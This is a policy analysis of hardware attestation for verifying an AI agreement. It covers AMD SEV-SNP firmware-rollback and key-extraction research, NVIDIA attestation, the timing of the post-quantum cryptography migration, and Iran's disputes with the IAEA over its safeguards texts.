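Buhren, Werling and Seifert (2019), in *Insecure Until Proven Updated*, examined AMD's first EPYC server processors, the Naples series. AMD had already fixed the firmware flaw they exploited, but the chips still let an owner load the flawed version. They extracted the signing keys of three processors and used them to make signatures that verified against AMD's certificates. With one of these keys, an operator could claim to run any firmware version, or claim SEV protection on a server that had none.

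SEV let customers demand a minimum firmware version, but the firmware itself enforced that demand, so an attacker who controlled the firmware could ignore it. AMD could have blocked the flawed version by changing the key that chips use to check firmware, but Buhren and colleagues examined ten firmware files from five motherboard makers and found no sign that it had. Even that change would have left the extracted keys valid. The researchers concluded that no software update could repair the Naples chips, and proposed that future chips use the firmware version in deriving the signing key.

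### A hash chain that runs one way

AMD did this in SEV-SNP (Secure Nested Paging), which it described in a white paper in January 2020 and first offered in its third-generation EPYC processors, known as Milan. Each piece of firmware has a security version number, a counter from 0 to 255 that AMD raises when it fixes a security flaw. Buhren and Krachenfels (2021), in *One Glitch to Rule Them All*, worked out by reverse engineering how the chip turns this number into a key. It starts from a root secret in its fuses, s_255, and for version v it applies the hash function SHA-384 to that secret 255 − v times:

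s_v = H^(255−v)(s_255)

The chip hashes the root secret 245 times for version 10 and 246 times for version 9. Firmware with the version 10 secret can therefore compute the version 9 secret with one more hash. Computing the version 10 secret from the version 9 secret would require inverting SHA-384, which is infeasible. So a flaw in version 9 exposes the keys for version 9 and all older versions, but a verifier that requires version 10 is safe.

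AMD chose a chain over unrelated keys for each version so that new firmware can still sign as an older version. Owners need this after an update because AMD takes some time to publish certificates for the new keys. This legacy option is harmless as long as the verifier sets a minimum version. Asad, McClurg and Woodhead (2026), in *AMD SEV-SNP*, write that an attacker can't compute one version's key from another's. That is true of the finished signing keys, but not of the secrets from which the firmware makes them.

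The real calculation covers several components, which on Milan include the program that starts the security processor (the bootloader), the SEV-SNP firmware, and the microcode of the main processor cores. The chip finishes the chain for the bootloader, adds eight zero bytes to the result, hashes it once more, and starts the next chain from that hash.

A later version number is therefore only as trustworthy as the ones before it. Flawed firmware that obtains the secret for bootloader version 3 can run the remaining chains arbitrarily and so produce a valid key for bootloader 3 with microcode 255. Buhren and Krachenfels don't count this as a vulnerability, because the key still reveals the old bootloader. But a verifier that checked only the microcode version would miss the old bootloader.

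Comparing the whole set of versions as one long number is also a mistake. Suppose the minimum is bootloader 4, SEV-SNP firmware 8 and microcode 20. A machine with versions 5, 2 and 3 would pass because 5 is greater than 4, even though its other two components are out of date. The IETF's draft *CoRIM-SEV* (2024) warns that this kind of ordering is vulnerable to downgrade attacks. The secretariat should give each component its own minimum and require a machine to meet all of them.

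### Four version fields and one minimum

A SEV-SNP report contains four sets of version numbers. The last column shows one component on a server whose operator has installed version 12 but has not yet made the update permanent:

| Field | What it records | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Current | The firmware running now | 12 |
| Reported | The version whose key signed the report | 11 |
| Committed | The oldest version to which the platform should agree to return | 11 |
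| Launch | The firmware running when the virtual machine started | 11 |

The secretariat should apply its minimum to the reported version, because the signing key depends on that version. To check a report, the secretariat reads the chip's ID and the reported version and asks AMD's server for the certificate that matches both. It then confirms that the certificate leads back to a copy of AMD's root key that it already holds, that AMD has not revoked the certificate, and that the signature is valid. It compares the version with its minimum only after these checks pass.

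A server that meets the minimum today could go back to version 11 tomorrow if its operator has not committed version 12. According to *The Definitive SEV Guest API Documentation*, part of the Linux kernel documentation, the host (the operator's side) issues the commit command. A treaty could require operators to issue it within, say, 30 days of each security update and require verifiers to reject reports whose committed version is too low.

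Cloud companies that don't want to reveal which chip a customer is using can sign attestation reports with a different key, which AMD issues to the company. Asad and colleagues explain that certificates for these keys leave out the chip's ID. A secretariat that relies on a chip registry would have to refuse reports signed this way.

If the root secret has not leaked, attestation can show whether a server has been patched. For example, a flaw in AMD's processors could let an administrator load malicious microcode. AMD released an update, and customers could confirm through the attestation report that a server had it. The newest report format also lists which fixes were active when the virtual machine started and which are active now.

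In *Formal Security Analysis of the AMD SEV-SNP Software Interface*, Paradžik, Derek and Horvat (2024) modelled the design mathematically and proved most of the security properties they examined. One exception concerns migration, which moves a running virtual machine to another server. AMD leaves much of this process to a helper program, the migration agent, and says little about how the agent must behave. A cloud provider might therefore convince an outsider that a virtual machine is on a server with up-to-date firmware when it is not. The researchers had not carried out the attack on real hardware. Since each attestation report identifies any migration agent, the secretariat could reject reports that name one.

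### The root secret gets out

Someone who has a chip's root secret can compute its signing keys for every version, including ones AMD has not released yet. Researchers have recovered root secrets from Milan processors twice.

Buhren and Krachenfels attacked AMD's server processors in 2021 by fault injection, which means physically disturbing a chip to cause an error. Their equipment cost about $42, and preparing one of their target systems took less than four hours. The attack worked on all three generations of EPYC processors then on the market, and it didn't depend on a firmware flaw that AMD could fix. For their Milan processor, they computed the keys for every possible combination of firmware versions. AMD acknowledged the findings but gave no official statement.

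In 2026 Muyan Shen and Yu Qin of the Chinese Academy of Sciences reached the same result on Milan with software alone, as they report in *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*. Their first attack, MilanLaunchy, uses outdated firmware to run their own code on the security processor. Their second, BadFuse, uses that access to recover the root secret. They reported MilanLaunchy to AMD on 6 January and BadFuse on 8 April, and kept MilanLaunchy confidential until 12 May at AMD's request.

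On that day AMD's *MilanLaunchy Firmware Loader* (2026) described MilanLaunchy as a "legacy attack" that AMD had mitigated in 2021, and said it is not possible on firmware from MilanPI 1.0.0.3 onwards. The notice doesn't mention BadFuse. AMD had replied to the BadFuse report on 29 April that its internal expert "doesn't believe any action is necessary", because an attacker would first need MilanLaunchy, which relies on a flaw already made public.

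AMD's answer is unconvincing because owners can reinstall the firmware from before 2021. Shen and Qin point out that the chip's permanent startup code has no protection against rollback and that nobody can change it after manufacture. The committed version therefore does not stop an owner who rewrites the storage that holds the firmware. SEV-SNP was supposed to make such a rollback visible because old firmware could sign only with old keys, but an owner who has the root secret can sign with new ones.

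Shen and Qin demonstrated their attack only on Milan, and neither result shows that the root secrets of AMD's later server processors can be extracted in the same way. Milan is still a useful test of how long such a design lasts. For an agreement signed in January 2020, when AMD published its white paper, the physical attack would have come in the second year and the software attack in the seventh.

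### One visit to an old version

An operator could start a server with old firmware once, recover the root secret and install the latest version the same week. Inspectors who came later would find only current firmware. With that secret, the government could sign forged reports for that chip with any version number. If the secretariat raised its minimum from version 10 to version 15, the government could put 15 in the reports.

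The secretariat should therefore judge a chip by the worst firmware it can run or has ever run, rather than by the version in its current report. Once someone publishes a flaw that exposes a model's root secret, raising the minimum firmware version does not fix that model, and the secretariat needs to set a retirement date for the hardware. The 2021 attack would have been reason enough to set one for Milan. As with old proofs, reports that the secretariat had already accepted would also be in doubt.

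The chip registry would limit the damage because the secretariat would notice an unlisted chip ID, or one ID reporting from many servers at once. The government would therefore have to recover a separate secret for each chip it wanted to fake, which would slow it down but not stop it. AMD can revoke the certificates of compromised chips, but only if it learns which ones they are.

Chip designers could also make the key depend on the firmware's contents. Buhren and Krachenfels propose having the startup code hash the next piece of firmware and mix that hash into the key. An attacker's modified firmware would then receive only a secret derived from its modified contents, whatever version number it carried. But every update would change the key, even one that fixed no security flaw, and new firmware could no longer sign as an older version. Cloud companies might find that inconvenient, but a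 secretariat that approved each release in advance would lose little. States would still have to settle who approves firmware.

Shen and Qin later found two independent ways to recover the root secret. They expect this scheme, in which keys depend on the firmware's contents, to block only one of them. Blocking the other requires a change to the hardware.

### The owner is outside the threat model

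A threat model is the list of attackers that a system is designed to withstand. Asad and colleagues explain that under SEV-SNP's threat model, customers don't have to trust the company that runs the server as the operator of the software that manages virtual machines, but they do have to trust it as the host of the physical machine. A treaty verifier can't trust the company in either role.

AMD sometimes goes further than its threat model requires. In December 2025 it released firmware updates for several EPYC series against an attack that might let someone run their own code on the security processor. AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* notes that the attack requires physical access and therefore falls outside the threat model, and describes the updates as an additional layer of defence. The notice also lists an item in the attestation report that corresponds to the fix. A treaty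 could not depend on such updates, however, because AMD has not committed to fixing the next attack of this kind.

The 2026 software attack is harder to dismiss because it assumes an attacker SEV-SNP was meant to withstand. This attacker has full control of the server's software and can replace its firmware, possibly remotely through the server's management controller.

NVIDIA's threat model for its AI chips builds on those of AMD and Intel. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2025) says the model covers an attacker who monitors the connection between processor and AI chip, changes the chip's firmware or removes the chip from the server. It excludes sophisticated physical attacks, such as opening the package to probe the memory inside. These attacks are difficult and very likely to ruin the chip, a risk that would deter a thief who has one chip more than a government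 that has ten thousand.

### What an NVIDIA report adds

NVIDIA's protected mode, which it calls confidential computing, first appeared in its Hopper generation of AI chips. Gu and colleagues examined it on the H100 and found that it needs a protected virtual machine on an AMD or Intel processor. The virtual machine holds the code and data before they go to the AI chip. The next generation, Blackwell, keeps this arrangement. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* describes a remote party that checks two reports together, one from an Intel processor about the virtual machine and one from the AI chip.

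The NVIDIA AI chip signs its own report with a key that it derives from a secret in its fuses and measurements of its firmware, so a stolen AMD root secret doesn't let anyone forge that report. Buhren and Krachenfels proposed a similar scheme for AMD. But the NVIDIA report covers the AI chip's firmware, driver and configuration, while the hash of the software in the virtual machine appears only in the AMD processor's report. A government with the right AMD root secret could combine a genuine report from an H100 with a forged report about the program that was using it.

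For most purposes in an agreement, the forged half is the one that matters, because the secretariat would know that a real H100 was running approved firmware but not whether it was doing the declared training run. The TEE.fail attack showed that Intel processors have the same problem.

NVIDIA handles old firmware differently from AMD. The AI chip's report contains 64 measurements and the versions of its driver and built-in firmware (VBIOS). The verifier downloads NVIDIA's signed lists of correct measurements for those versions and compares them with the measurements in the report. On its own, this procedure accepts old firmware as long as it is genuine, because the verifier chooses the lists using the versions in the device's own report, much as the flawed JWT libraries took the algorithm from the token's header.

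Two things can prevent a rollback from passing. The first is revocation, where the verifier checks with NVIDIA's online service that the certificates behind the lists are still valid. NVIDIA's *GPU Claims* describes a warning that appears when NVIDIA has put a certificate on hold. The secretariat would have to decide in advance to treat this warning as a failure, or its software might record the warning and continue.

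The other is a minimum version that the verifier sets itself. The verifier can't treat the existence of a list for a version as approval of that version, because old lists stay available. The IETF's page *NVIDIA Endorsement Distribution API* shows one for driver version 535.104.05, whereas Gu and colleagues were already testing version 570. Minimums also vary by model. NVIDIA's *Trusted Computing Solutions Release Notes* require VBIOS 96.00.D9 for the H100 and H200, but 96.00.D0 for the H20 and 96.00.5E for the H800, two models that NVIDIA made for the Chinese market. An agreement between the United States and China would need a separate minimum for each model, and each side would want to know the reason for any lower minimum on the other's chips.

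NVIDIA has also begun to restrict rollback on the chip. NVIDIA's *Secure AI Compatibility Matrix* states that users of its protected mode who install Hopper firmware 1.8.0 or later have no supported way to return to 1.7.1 or earlier. That could mean the hardware blocks the older firmware, or only that NVIDIA won't help if something goes wrong. A treaty needs the hardware to block it. Outsiders would struggle to confirm that it does, since Gu and colleagues found that most of the protected mode's components are closed and NVIDIA documents them only in outline. Before relying on these chips, the secretariat should take some from its own stock, try to install every earlier release, and record which releases still start.

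## Post-quantum migration: retiring algorithms by a fixed date

The signature algorithm on attestation reports will need replacing during a ten-year agreement. AMD's and NVIDIA's chips sign their reports with elliptic-curve keys, and a large enough quantum computer could work out an elliptic-curve or RSA private key from the public one. Nobody has built such a machine, but governments have set dates for retiring both families of algorithms. RSA and elliptic curves protect most web traffic, software updates and digital certificates, so this is the largest planned retirement of cryptography under way.

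### The timetables

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which sets cryptographic standards for US civilian agencies, published the first replacements in August 2024, including ML-KEM for key exchange and ML-DSA for signatures. Both rely on problems about lattices, regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions. In October 2026 NIST published its final plan for retiring the old algorithms, *Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography Standards* (Moody, Perlner and colleagues, 2026).

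National security systems follow a separate NSA list of algorithms and dates, the Commercial National Security Algorithm Suite 2.0 (CNSA 2.0). An executive order of June 2026 set earlier deadlines for the most important civilian systems.

| Source of the date | Systems | Date | Requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| NSA, CNSA 2.0 | New purchases for national security systems | From 1 January 2027 | Quantum-resistant algorithms |
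| NSA, CNSA 2.0 | Firmware signing and network equipment in those systems | 2030 | Only CNSA 2.0 algorithms |
| Executive Order 14412 | High-value and high-impact federal systems | By 31 December 2030 | Post-quantum key exchange |
| Executive Order 14412 | The same federal systems | By 31 December 2031 | Post-quantum signatures |
| NIST | All systems that follow NIST standards | After 2030 | RSA and elliptic curves deprecated |
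| NIST | All systems that follow NIST standards | After 2035 | RSA and elliptic curves disallowed |

The NIST dates come from *NIST to Disallow Quantum-Vulnerable Cryptography After 2035* (EconoTimes, 2026), the executive order's dates from *NIST Publishes Guidance to Meet Federal Post-Quantum Deadlines* (Coker, 2026), and the 2027 date from *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026). The NSA's 2030 date comes from Encryption Consulting, a security company, which describes it as a planning target that the agency could still adjust.

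The migration's target algorithms are less settled than its dates suggest. Presenting CNSA 2.0 in March, Stern (2026) expected no major revisions to its list of algorithms during the transition. Otto reports that about nine months later, the AI company Anthropic published results that weaken the mathematics behind ML-KEM and ML-DSA. The attack isn't practical, but the company is now "somewhat less confident" in that mathematics over the long run. Parties to a treaty that named ML-DSA as its permanent signature algorithm would already have reason to review that choice.

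### What "deprecated" permits

An organisation may keep using a deprecated algorithm, but at its own risk. Once NIST disallows the algorithm, systems that follow NIST standards may no longer use it. The five years between deprecation and disallowance give owners of older or lower-risk systems more time to migrate.

The original draft by Moody, Perlner and colleagues (2024) would have deprecated 2,048-bit RSA after 2030 but kept stronger keys fully acceptable until NIST disallowed them in 2035. Moody (2024) announced the draft on a public mailing list in *NISTIR 8647, Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography Standards*. Mike Gardiner replied that it seemed odd to treat an algorithm as acceptable a few months before banning it. According to *NIST IR 8547 Final* (Ivezic, 2026), the final version deprecates RSA and elliptic curves at every approved key size after 2030.

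"At your own risk" is a sensible rule for a bank protecting its own records, but in an AI agreement the operator would choose the deprecated algorithm and the secretariat would bear the risk of a forged report. The operator wouldn't even have to lie about its chips, because the rules would allow the old signature. A treaty could still have a deprecation period, but it should place some burden on operators who use the old algorithm, such as an inspection of every site that files reports under it.

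NIST also has a category called legacy use, which allows checking old signatures but not making new ones. An archive of inspection reports needs this permission. But a forger who breaks the algorithm in year eight can backdate a new report to year two, so the secretariat needs separate evidence of when each signature was made.

### Whether to use two algorithms at once

A hybrid mode combines an old algorithm with a new one, such as P-256 with ML-KEM in IKEv2, so that an attacker has to break both. Ivezic reports that NIST's final plan confirms a route for certifying products that use hybrid modes.

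Government agencies disagree about whether to use hybrids, which combine an old algorithm with a new one. The German and French cybersecurity agencies have recommended them because mathematicians have studied the new algorithms for less time. The NSA has told owners of national security systems that it trusts the CNSA 2.0 algorithms by themselves, although Encryption Consulting notes that the agency allows hybrids in some categories if the new algorithm is present and preferred. EconoTimes reports that NIST expects hybrids to help some users but warns that they add complexity, cost and security risks. Owners who use hybrids will also have to migrate again later to remove the old algorithm.

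Events in 2026 strengthened both cases. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described an attack that significantly weakens HAWK, a candidate for a post-quantum signature standard. HAWK was not yet in use, but a second signature would have helped protect an early adopter. The lattice results that Otto describes also support using a second signature. But the older algorithm in a hybrid protects less if somebody finds a faster attack on elliptic curves.

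When a site signs with both an elliptic-curve algorithm and ML-DSA, security depends largely on whether the secretariat requires both signatures or accepts either one. Suppose elliptic curves have a 30% chance of failing within ten years and ML-DSA, independently, has a 5% chance. If the secretariat requires both signatures, a forger needs both algorithms to fail, which has a probability of 1.5%. If it accepts either one, the probability rises to 33.5%, which is worse than the 30% for elliptic curves alone. Programmers might easily choose the second rule during a migration because it keeps every old site connected.

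A hybrid that requires both signatures would also suit two states that don't trust each other's standards. China has begun collecting proposals for its own post-quantum algorithms. Each report could carry one signature under an algorithm the United States prefers and another under one China prefers. A government with a secret attack on one algorithm would still need an attack on the other to forge a report. The chip would also have to keep the two signing keys separate, since the physical attacks on AMD and Intel processors would otherwise expose both together.

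### When the change starts too late

The cryptographer Michele Mosca proposed a simple test for whether a migration is on time. Let x be the number of years that evidence must stay valid, y the number of years that replacement takes, and z the number of years until someone can break the old algorithm. The change starts too late if

x + y > z

Suppose an AI agreement needs reports to stay valid for 10 years, the secretariat takes 3 years to replace the signature algorithm, and that algorithm is broken in 8 years. The last reports signed with the old algorithm would need to stay valid until year 13, five years after the break.

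| When the site signs the report | Must stay valid until | Years exposed after the break |
|---|---|---|
| Two years ago | Year 8 | 0 |
| Today | Year 10 | 2 |
| Year 3, just before the changeover ends | Year 13 | 5 |

To avoid any exposure, the secretariat would have had to start the replacement five years ago and finish it two years ago. Even an instant replacement today would leave the last two years of reports exposed.

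Three years is optimistic for y. NIST estimates that adopting the new algorithms across existing technology could take 10 to 20 years, according to EconoTimes. EconoTimes also reports that the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found in October that none of the 24 agencies it reviewed had fully carried out three preparatory practices. Among other problems, agencies had incomplete inventories of their systems, and they can't replace an algorithm without knowing where it is. A treaty secretariat might do better with a few hundred registered data centres, but only if the chips can change their signature algorithm. If a chip's permanent startup code checks firmware with RSA, the owner has to replace the chip.

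The value of z is a guess. Coker cites warnings from technology companies that a quantum computer able to break these algorithms could appear within five years, but other forecasts are much later. A secretariat wastes money if it assumes too early a date, but it may be unable to tell which reports are genuine if it assumes too late a date.

The inequality matters most for secrets, because someone who records encrypted inspection data today can keep it until the encryption can be broken, and the owner can't re-encrypt the stolen copy. This threat, known as "harvest now, decrypt later", is a good reason to replace key exchange before signatures, as the executive order does. Signed records are easier to protect, because an archive can add new protection to them before the old protection fails.

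### Dates that slip and dates that jump

SHA-1, one of the hash functions in TLS 1.1, has been especially slow to retire. In 2005 the cryptographer Xiaoyun Wang and two colleagues described a way to find collisions faster than by trial and error. NIST told agencies to stop using SHA-1 for new signatures after 2010, but then let them continue at their own risk until the end of 2013. Major browsers accepted SHA-1 certificates until 2017, the year researchers first published two different files with the same SHA-1 hash. NIST plans to end the function's remaining uses by the end of 2030, 25 years after Wang's result.

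Retirement dates can also move earlier, and published factoring results may give little warning. MathWorld (2005) reported that researchers factored a 640-bit RSA number in November 2005. Researchers factored a 768-bit number in December 2009 and an 829-bit number in 2020, an average increase of about six bits a year between those two results.

The usual formula for the number field sieve's running time implies that factoring a 1,024-bit number takes roughly 200 times as much work as factoring an 829-bit one, and that factoring a 2,048-bit number takes more than 200 billion times as much. This method remains far too slow to break 2,048-bit keys, so a faster attack would have to come from new mathematics or a quantum computer.

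In a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) disclosed that researchers testing unreleased models at the two companies had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies reported the weaknesses to the US government and restricted access to the findings. They are not publishing their methods or exactly when they made the discoveries. According to the statement, the findings don't affect NIST's post-quantum standards and pose no immediate threat to the public. But the companies brought forward the migration of their own systems from several years away to the first half of 2027.

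A retirement plan based only on the published record would not have accounted for this. Both firms now intend to finish migrating before NIST deprecates the algorithms they are leaving.

### When only one side knows about a break

The joint statement doesn't name the affected algorithms, and official descriptions of the danger differ. The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026) reports that the NSA called the discoveries a significant threat in a notice, while three federal bodies, including the NSA, said in a statement that they had found no immediate and widespread threat. VandeHei's *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (2026) reports that the companies had not cracked encryption but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power.

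Outsiders tried to infer which algorithms were affected. Tsai (2026), in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*, quotes Cloudflare's chief executive, Matthew Prince, who, after a briefing, advised people to assume that anything using RSA or elliptic curves was affected. In its own advisory, the NSA tells owners to look for algorithms outside its approved lists, including most elliptic curves other than P-384 and P-521. Garrett (2026), in *What do we do with keys?*, cautions that the lists don't show which algorithms are weak, because the NSA usually recommends only one algorithm of each type.

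According to VandeHei, the private talks between the companies and the US government took place in the summer. If an agreement between the United States and China had relied on the affected algorithms this autumn, the US government would have known about the weaknesses months before China received any public warning, though China may have made its own discoveries.

States have kept such knowledge secret before. IBM's designers knew in 1974 about differential cryptanalysis, a method of attacking ciphers, and kept it secret at the NSA's request. Academic researchers published it about 16 years later. IBM had used the knowledge to strengthen a cipher, but secret attacks can also be used for spying. In 2012 researchers found that the Flame spyware carried a forged Microsoft certificate. Flame's makers had forged it with an unpublished variant of the collision attack on MD5, which worked because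 a Microsoft licensing service still signed with MD5.

In the year-seven example, the government exploits a publicly known flaw, and the secretariat can respond by raising its floor. Suppose instead that the government has privately broken the signature algorithm in the new format. The operator reports in the newest approved mode from up-to-date chips, and its declarations match the chip registry, but the government forges the signatures. The government also has a motive to defend the algorithm whenever the parties review it, and it can use the same arguments about cost and the immaturity of the alternatives that honest governments will make.

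A fixed retirement date limits the damage from a secret break because it takes effect whether or not anyone discovers the break. If the government breaks an algorithm in year four and outside researchers find the flaw in year nine, a secretariat that waits for publication accepts forged reports for five years. If the treaty requires a replacement in year five, that period falls to one year. However, frequent replacement brings in algorithms that researchers have had less time to attack, and the government may have a secret attack on the next one too. Requiring two signatures based on different mathematics reduces that risk.

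The parties could also agree that none of them may argue for keeping an algorithm in the treaty after retiring it from their own classified systems. A government that knows an algorithm is broken will want to protect its own secrets, and a large migration is hard to hide completely. The rule would be easier to apply to the United States, which publishes the NSA's list of approved algorithms, than to a country that keeps its choices secret.

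The cryptographer Matthew Green explains in *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026) that a complete attack is easy to check because anyone can run the code and see whether it recovers keys. If a party wants to report a break without revealing how it works, a secretariat could test the claim without the code. It could generate a new key pair, give the party only the public key and ask it to sign a message the secretariat chooses. A valid signature would prove the break and trigger emergency retirement, while a party that had invented a break to disrupt inspections couldn't produce one.

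This test doesn't work for an attack that is faster than expected but still too expensive to carry out. Green notes that such results are harder to verify. A computer can check a formal proof, but experts still have to confirm that the theorem describes the right problem. The weaknesses behind the December warning may be like this. The secretariat would need a rule for retiring an algorithm on strong but incomplete evidence, and the rule should let it act before every party agrees.

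### Keeping old evidence credible

RFC 4998, *Evidence Record Syntax (ERS)* (Gondrom, Brandner and Pordesch, 2007), describes how an archive can preserve signed records after their original algorithms fail. The method relies on a time-stamping authority, which signs a hash together with the current date.

1. The archive hashes each report it received that day. It then hashes the results in pairs, and the results of those in pairs, until one value remains.
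2. The authority time-stamps that value, so one signature covers the whole batch. In a batch of a million reports, about 20 hashes are enough to show that a particular report was included.
3. Before the authority's signature algorithm becomes weak, the archive gets a new time stamp, under a stronger algorithm, on the old time stamp.
4. Before the hash function becomes weak, the archive hashes the original reports again with a new function, together with all their earlier time stamps, and has the result time-stamped.

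Suppose a chip signs a report in year two with an elliptic-curve key, and the authority stamps it that day with RSA. In year six the archive adds a stamp that uses ML-DSA. Both older algorithms fail in year eight, and someone disputes the report in year twelve. The ML-DSA stamp proves that the RSA stamp existed in year six, when nobody could forge one. The RSA stamp is therefore genuine and proves that the report existed in year two, when nobody could forge its elliptic-curve signature either.

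With renewal, the secretariat needs to replace the old algorithm in new reports and re-stamp the archive before that algorithm is broken. The algorithm no longer has to last for the ten years that a report must stay valid. If replacement takes three years and re-stamping takes one, the secretariat finishes four years before the break. Re-stamping after the break is useless, because by then anyone who can forge the old stamp can add false reports to the archive.

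Step 4 raises a problem specific to AI agreements that RFC 4998 doesn't discuss. An archive can rehash only the files it holds, but under the commitment schemes proposed for AI verification, the operator keeps its training data and code, and the secretariat has only a fingerprint. When the hash function nears retirement, the secretariat has to ask the operator for a new fingerprint and confirm that it belongs to the same files. It could check this inside the neutral data centre, or ask for a cryptographic proof that both fingerprints match the same hidden files.

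The operator also has an advantage over an outside forger because it creates the files. Once collisions are practical, it can prepare an honest file and a dishonest one with the same fingerprint before committing to either. An outsider would have to find a second file that matches a fingerprint already on record, which is much harder. A simple precaution is to take two fingerprints of every file, starting in the first year, using hash functions with different designs. The CNSA 2.0 list that Stern presents includes a suitable pair, SHA-384 and SHA3-384, although it limits SHA3-384 to uses inside hardware.

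A secret break is harder to handle because the secretariat won't know that its deadline has passed. A government that can forge the authority's signature in year five could create a stamp dated year two, attach it to a false report and submit both for renewal in year six. The archive should therefore renew only records that it already holds, and the parties need a way to check its list without relying on any signature. Surety, a time-stamping company, began printing a hash of its records in the *New York Times* every week in 1995. The parties to an AI agreement could exchange the top hash of each month's reports on paper and keep the copies in their capitals. To insert a false report from year two, the government would then have to alter another country's paper copy or find a different set of reports that matches a hash already on paper, which is much harder than preparing a collision.

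## Nuclear safeguards: states that keep or return to an older text

Legal rules also have versions, and a state may prefer an older one. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear programmes, has spent decades trying to move states from older texts to stricter ones. Iran accepted a stricter reporting rule in 2003 but announced in 2007 that it was returning to the old one. Other states still have a 1974 protocol that suspends most inspections, although the IAEA's governing board called it a weakness in 2005.

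These are disputes over what states have to do. The inspected party openly chose the weaker version, and the inspectors had no simple way to refuse it. Nobody attacked any cryptography or tampered with a message.

### When to declare a new plant

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) requires each state without nuclear weapons to sign a safeguards agreement with the IAEA. The agreement leaves many details to a second document, the subsidiary arrangements. Code 3.1 of that document sets the deadline for a state to give the IAEA the design of a new nuclear facility. Inspectors use the design to plan their checks, and visit during construction to make sure nobody builds in a hidden route for removing material.

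Article 42 of Iran's agreement says only that design information must arrive as early as possible before nuclear material enters a new facility. Code 3.1 turns that into a deadline:

| Version | When the state must provide design information |
|---|---|
| Original text, which Iran accepted in 1976 | Normally at least 180 days before the facility is due to receive nuclear material |
| Modified text, from 1992 | As soon as the state decides to build the facility or authorises construction, with more detail as the design develops |

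The IAEA's Board of Governors, a group of 35 member states, changed the text after inspectors found a large secret weapons programme in Iraq in 1991. For a plant that takes five years to build, the IAEA may get six months' notice under the original text and gets about five years' under the modified one.

The modified text also makes a violation easier to recognise. Suppose a satellite photographs a half-built, undeclared enrichment plant. Under the original text, the government can reply that it was going to declare the plant later, and nobody can prove otherwise. Iran had this defence in August 2002, when an opposition group revealed the enrichment plant at Natanz. The modified text removes the defence because the declaration would already be overdue.

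### Iran accepts the new text and goes back

Iran accepted the modified text in a letter of 26 February 2003, days after the IAEA's director general had visited Natanz. On 24 March 2007 the UN Security Council tightened its sanctions on Iran in resolution 1747. The next day a government spokesman called the resolution illegal and announced that the cabinet had suspended the code, according to World Nuclear News' *Iran defiant as UN imposes further sanctions*. On 29 March Iran informed the IAEA by letter that it would return to the original text.

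Iranian officials argued that Iran had applied the modified text voluntarily and that its parliament had never ratified it. An Iranian news report from that week, reproduced in Iran Watch's *IAEO* (2007), also claimed that the NPT required only six months' notice. The NPT sets no such deadline, and the six months come from the original Code 3.1.

In *Statement by the Legal Adviser* (2009), the IAEA took the view that Iran and the agency had agreed on the modified text, so neither could amend or suspend it alone. It also considered Iran to be acting inconsistently with its subsidiary arrangements by withholding designs for a planned power plant at Darkhovin and updated designs for a reactor at Arak.

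The adviser stopped short of calling this a breach of the safeguards agreement. Article 42 is broadly worded, and the IAEA had for many years accepted the original text as satisfying it, which now supported Iran's case. More than 60 other states still held the old protocol for small quantities of material, so they were not yet bound by anything like the modified text.

An AI agreement would have the same problem if it set a general duty to report "in good time" and left the deadline to an annex. A government that went back to an earlier annex could claim that it was still meeting the duty. To prevent this, the agreement could provide that only compliance with the current annex satisfies the duty.

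Iran also used the old text's later deadline to refuse an inspection. In April 2007 it told the IAEA that, since designs were no longer due so early, inspectors had no reason to visit the unfinished reactor at Arak. The legal adviser rejected this argument more firmly. Code 3.1 governs when a state must submit its designs, while Article 48 gives the IAEA a continuing right to check designs it already has. Refusing the visit was therefore inconsistent with the safeguards agreement itself.

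### Fordow

On 21 September 2009 Iran told the IAEA that it was building a second enrichment plant, inside a mountain at Fordow, near Qom. Four days later the leaders of the United States, France and Britain announced that their intelligence services had been watching the site.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| Second half of 2007 | Iran decides to build the plant, by its own account. The modified text requires a declaration now. |
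| September 2009 | Iran declares the plant. |
| About mid-2011 | A declaration would fall due under the original text. |
| December 2011 | Iran begins feeding uranium into the plant. |

Iran was about two years late under one text and almost two years early under the other. Iran said it had done more than the rules required, while the IAEA said Iran had failed to meet its obligations.

Iran dates the decision to a few months after it returned to the original text, but satellite images showed that construction had resumed in 2006, when Iran still accepted the modified text. If Iran made the decision then, it gave notice late even by its own reading of the law. A weakness of the modified text is that its deadline runs from a decision that a government makes in private. An AI agreement could instead set the deadline from an event that outsiders can see or document, such as the first groundwork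 for a data centre or the first large order for chips.

In June 2010 the Security Council adopted resolution 1929, which required Iran to apply the modified text. The Council can bind a UN member without its consent, so for most governments this settled the legal question. Iran rejected the resolution and didn't change its practice.

### From the nuclear deal to Isfahan

Iran went back to the modified text in January 2016, as part of its 2015 nuclear deal with six powers. The United States left the deal in 2018, and Iran again stopped applying the modified text on 23 February 2021. Iran has applied the modified text for about five of the nearly 20 years since it first returned to the older text.

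The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (June 2026) shows the consequences. Iran has announced several new reactors since 2021, and in late 2023 an Iranian vice-president said excavation for one of them would start within days, but the IAEA has received early designs for none of them. Among states with significant nuclear activities and a comprehensive safeguards agreement, only Iran does not apply the modified text. The report describes this as contrary to the safeguards agreement, which is stronger language than the legal adviser used in 2009.

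Resolution 1929 lapsed under the nuclear deal, but the IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2026) treats it and five other resolutions as back in force since 28 September 2025. Iran disputes their validity.

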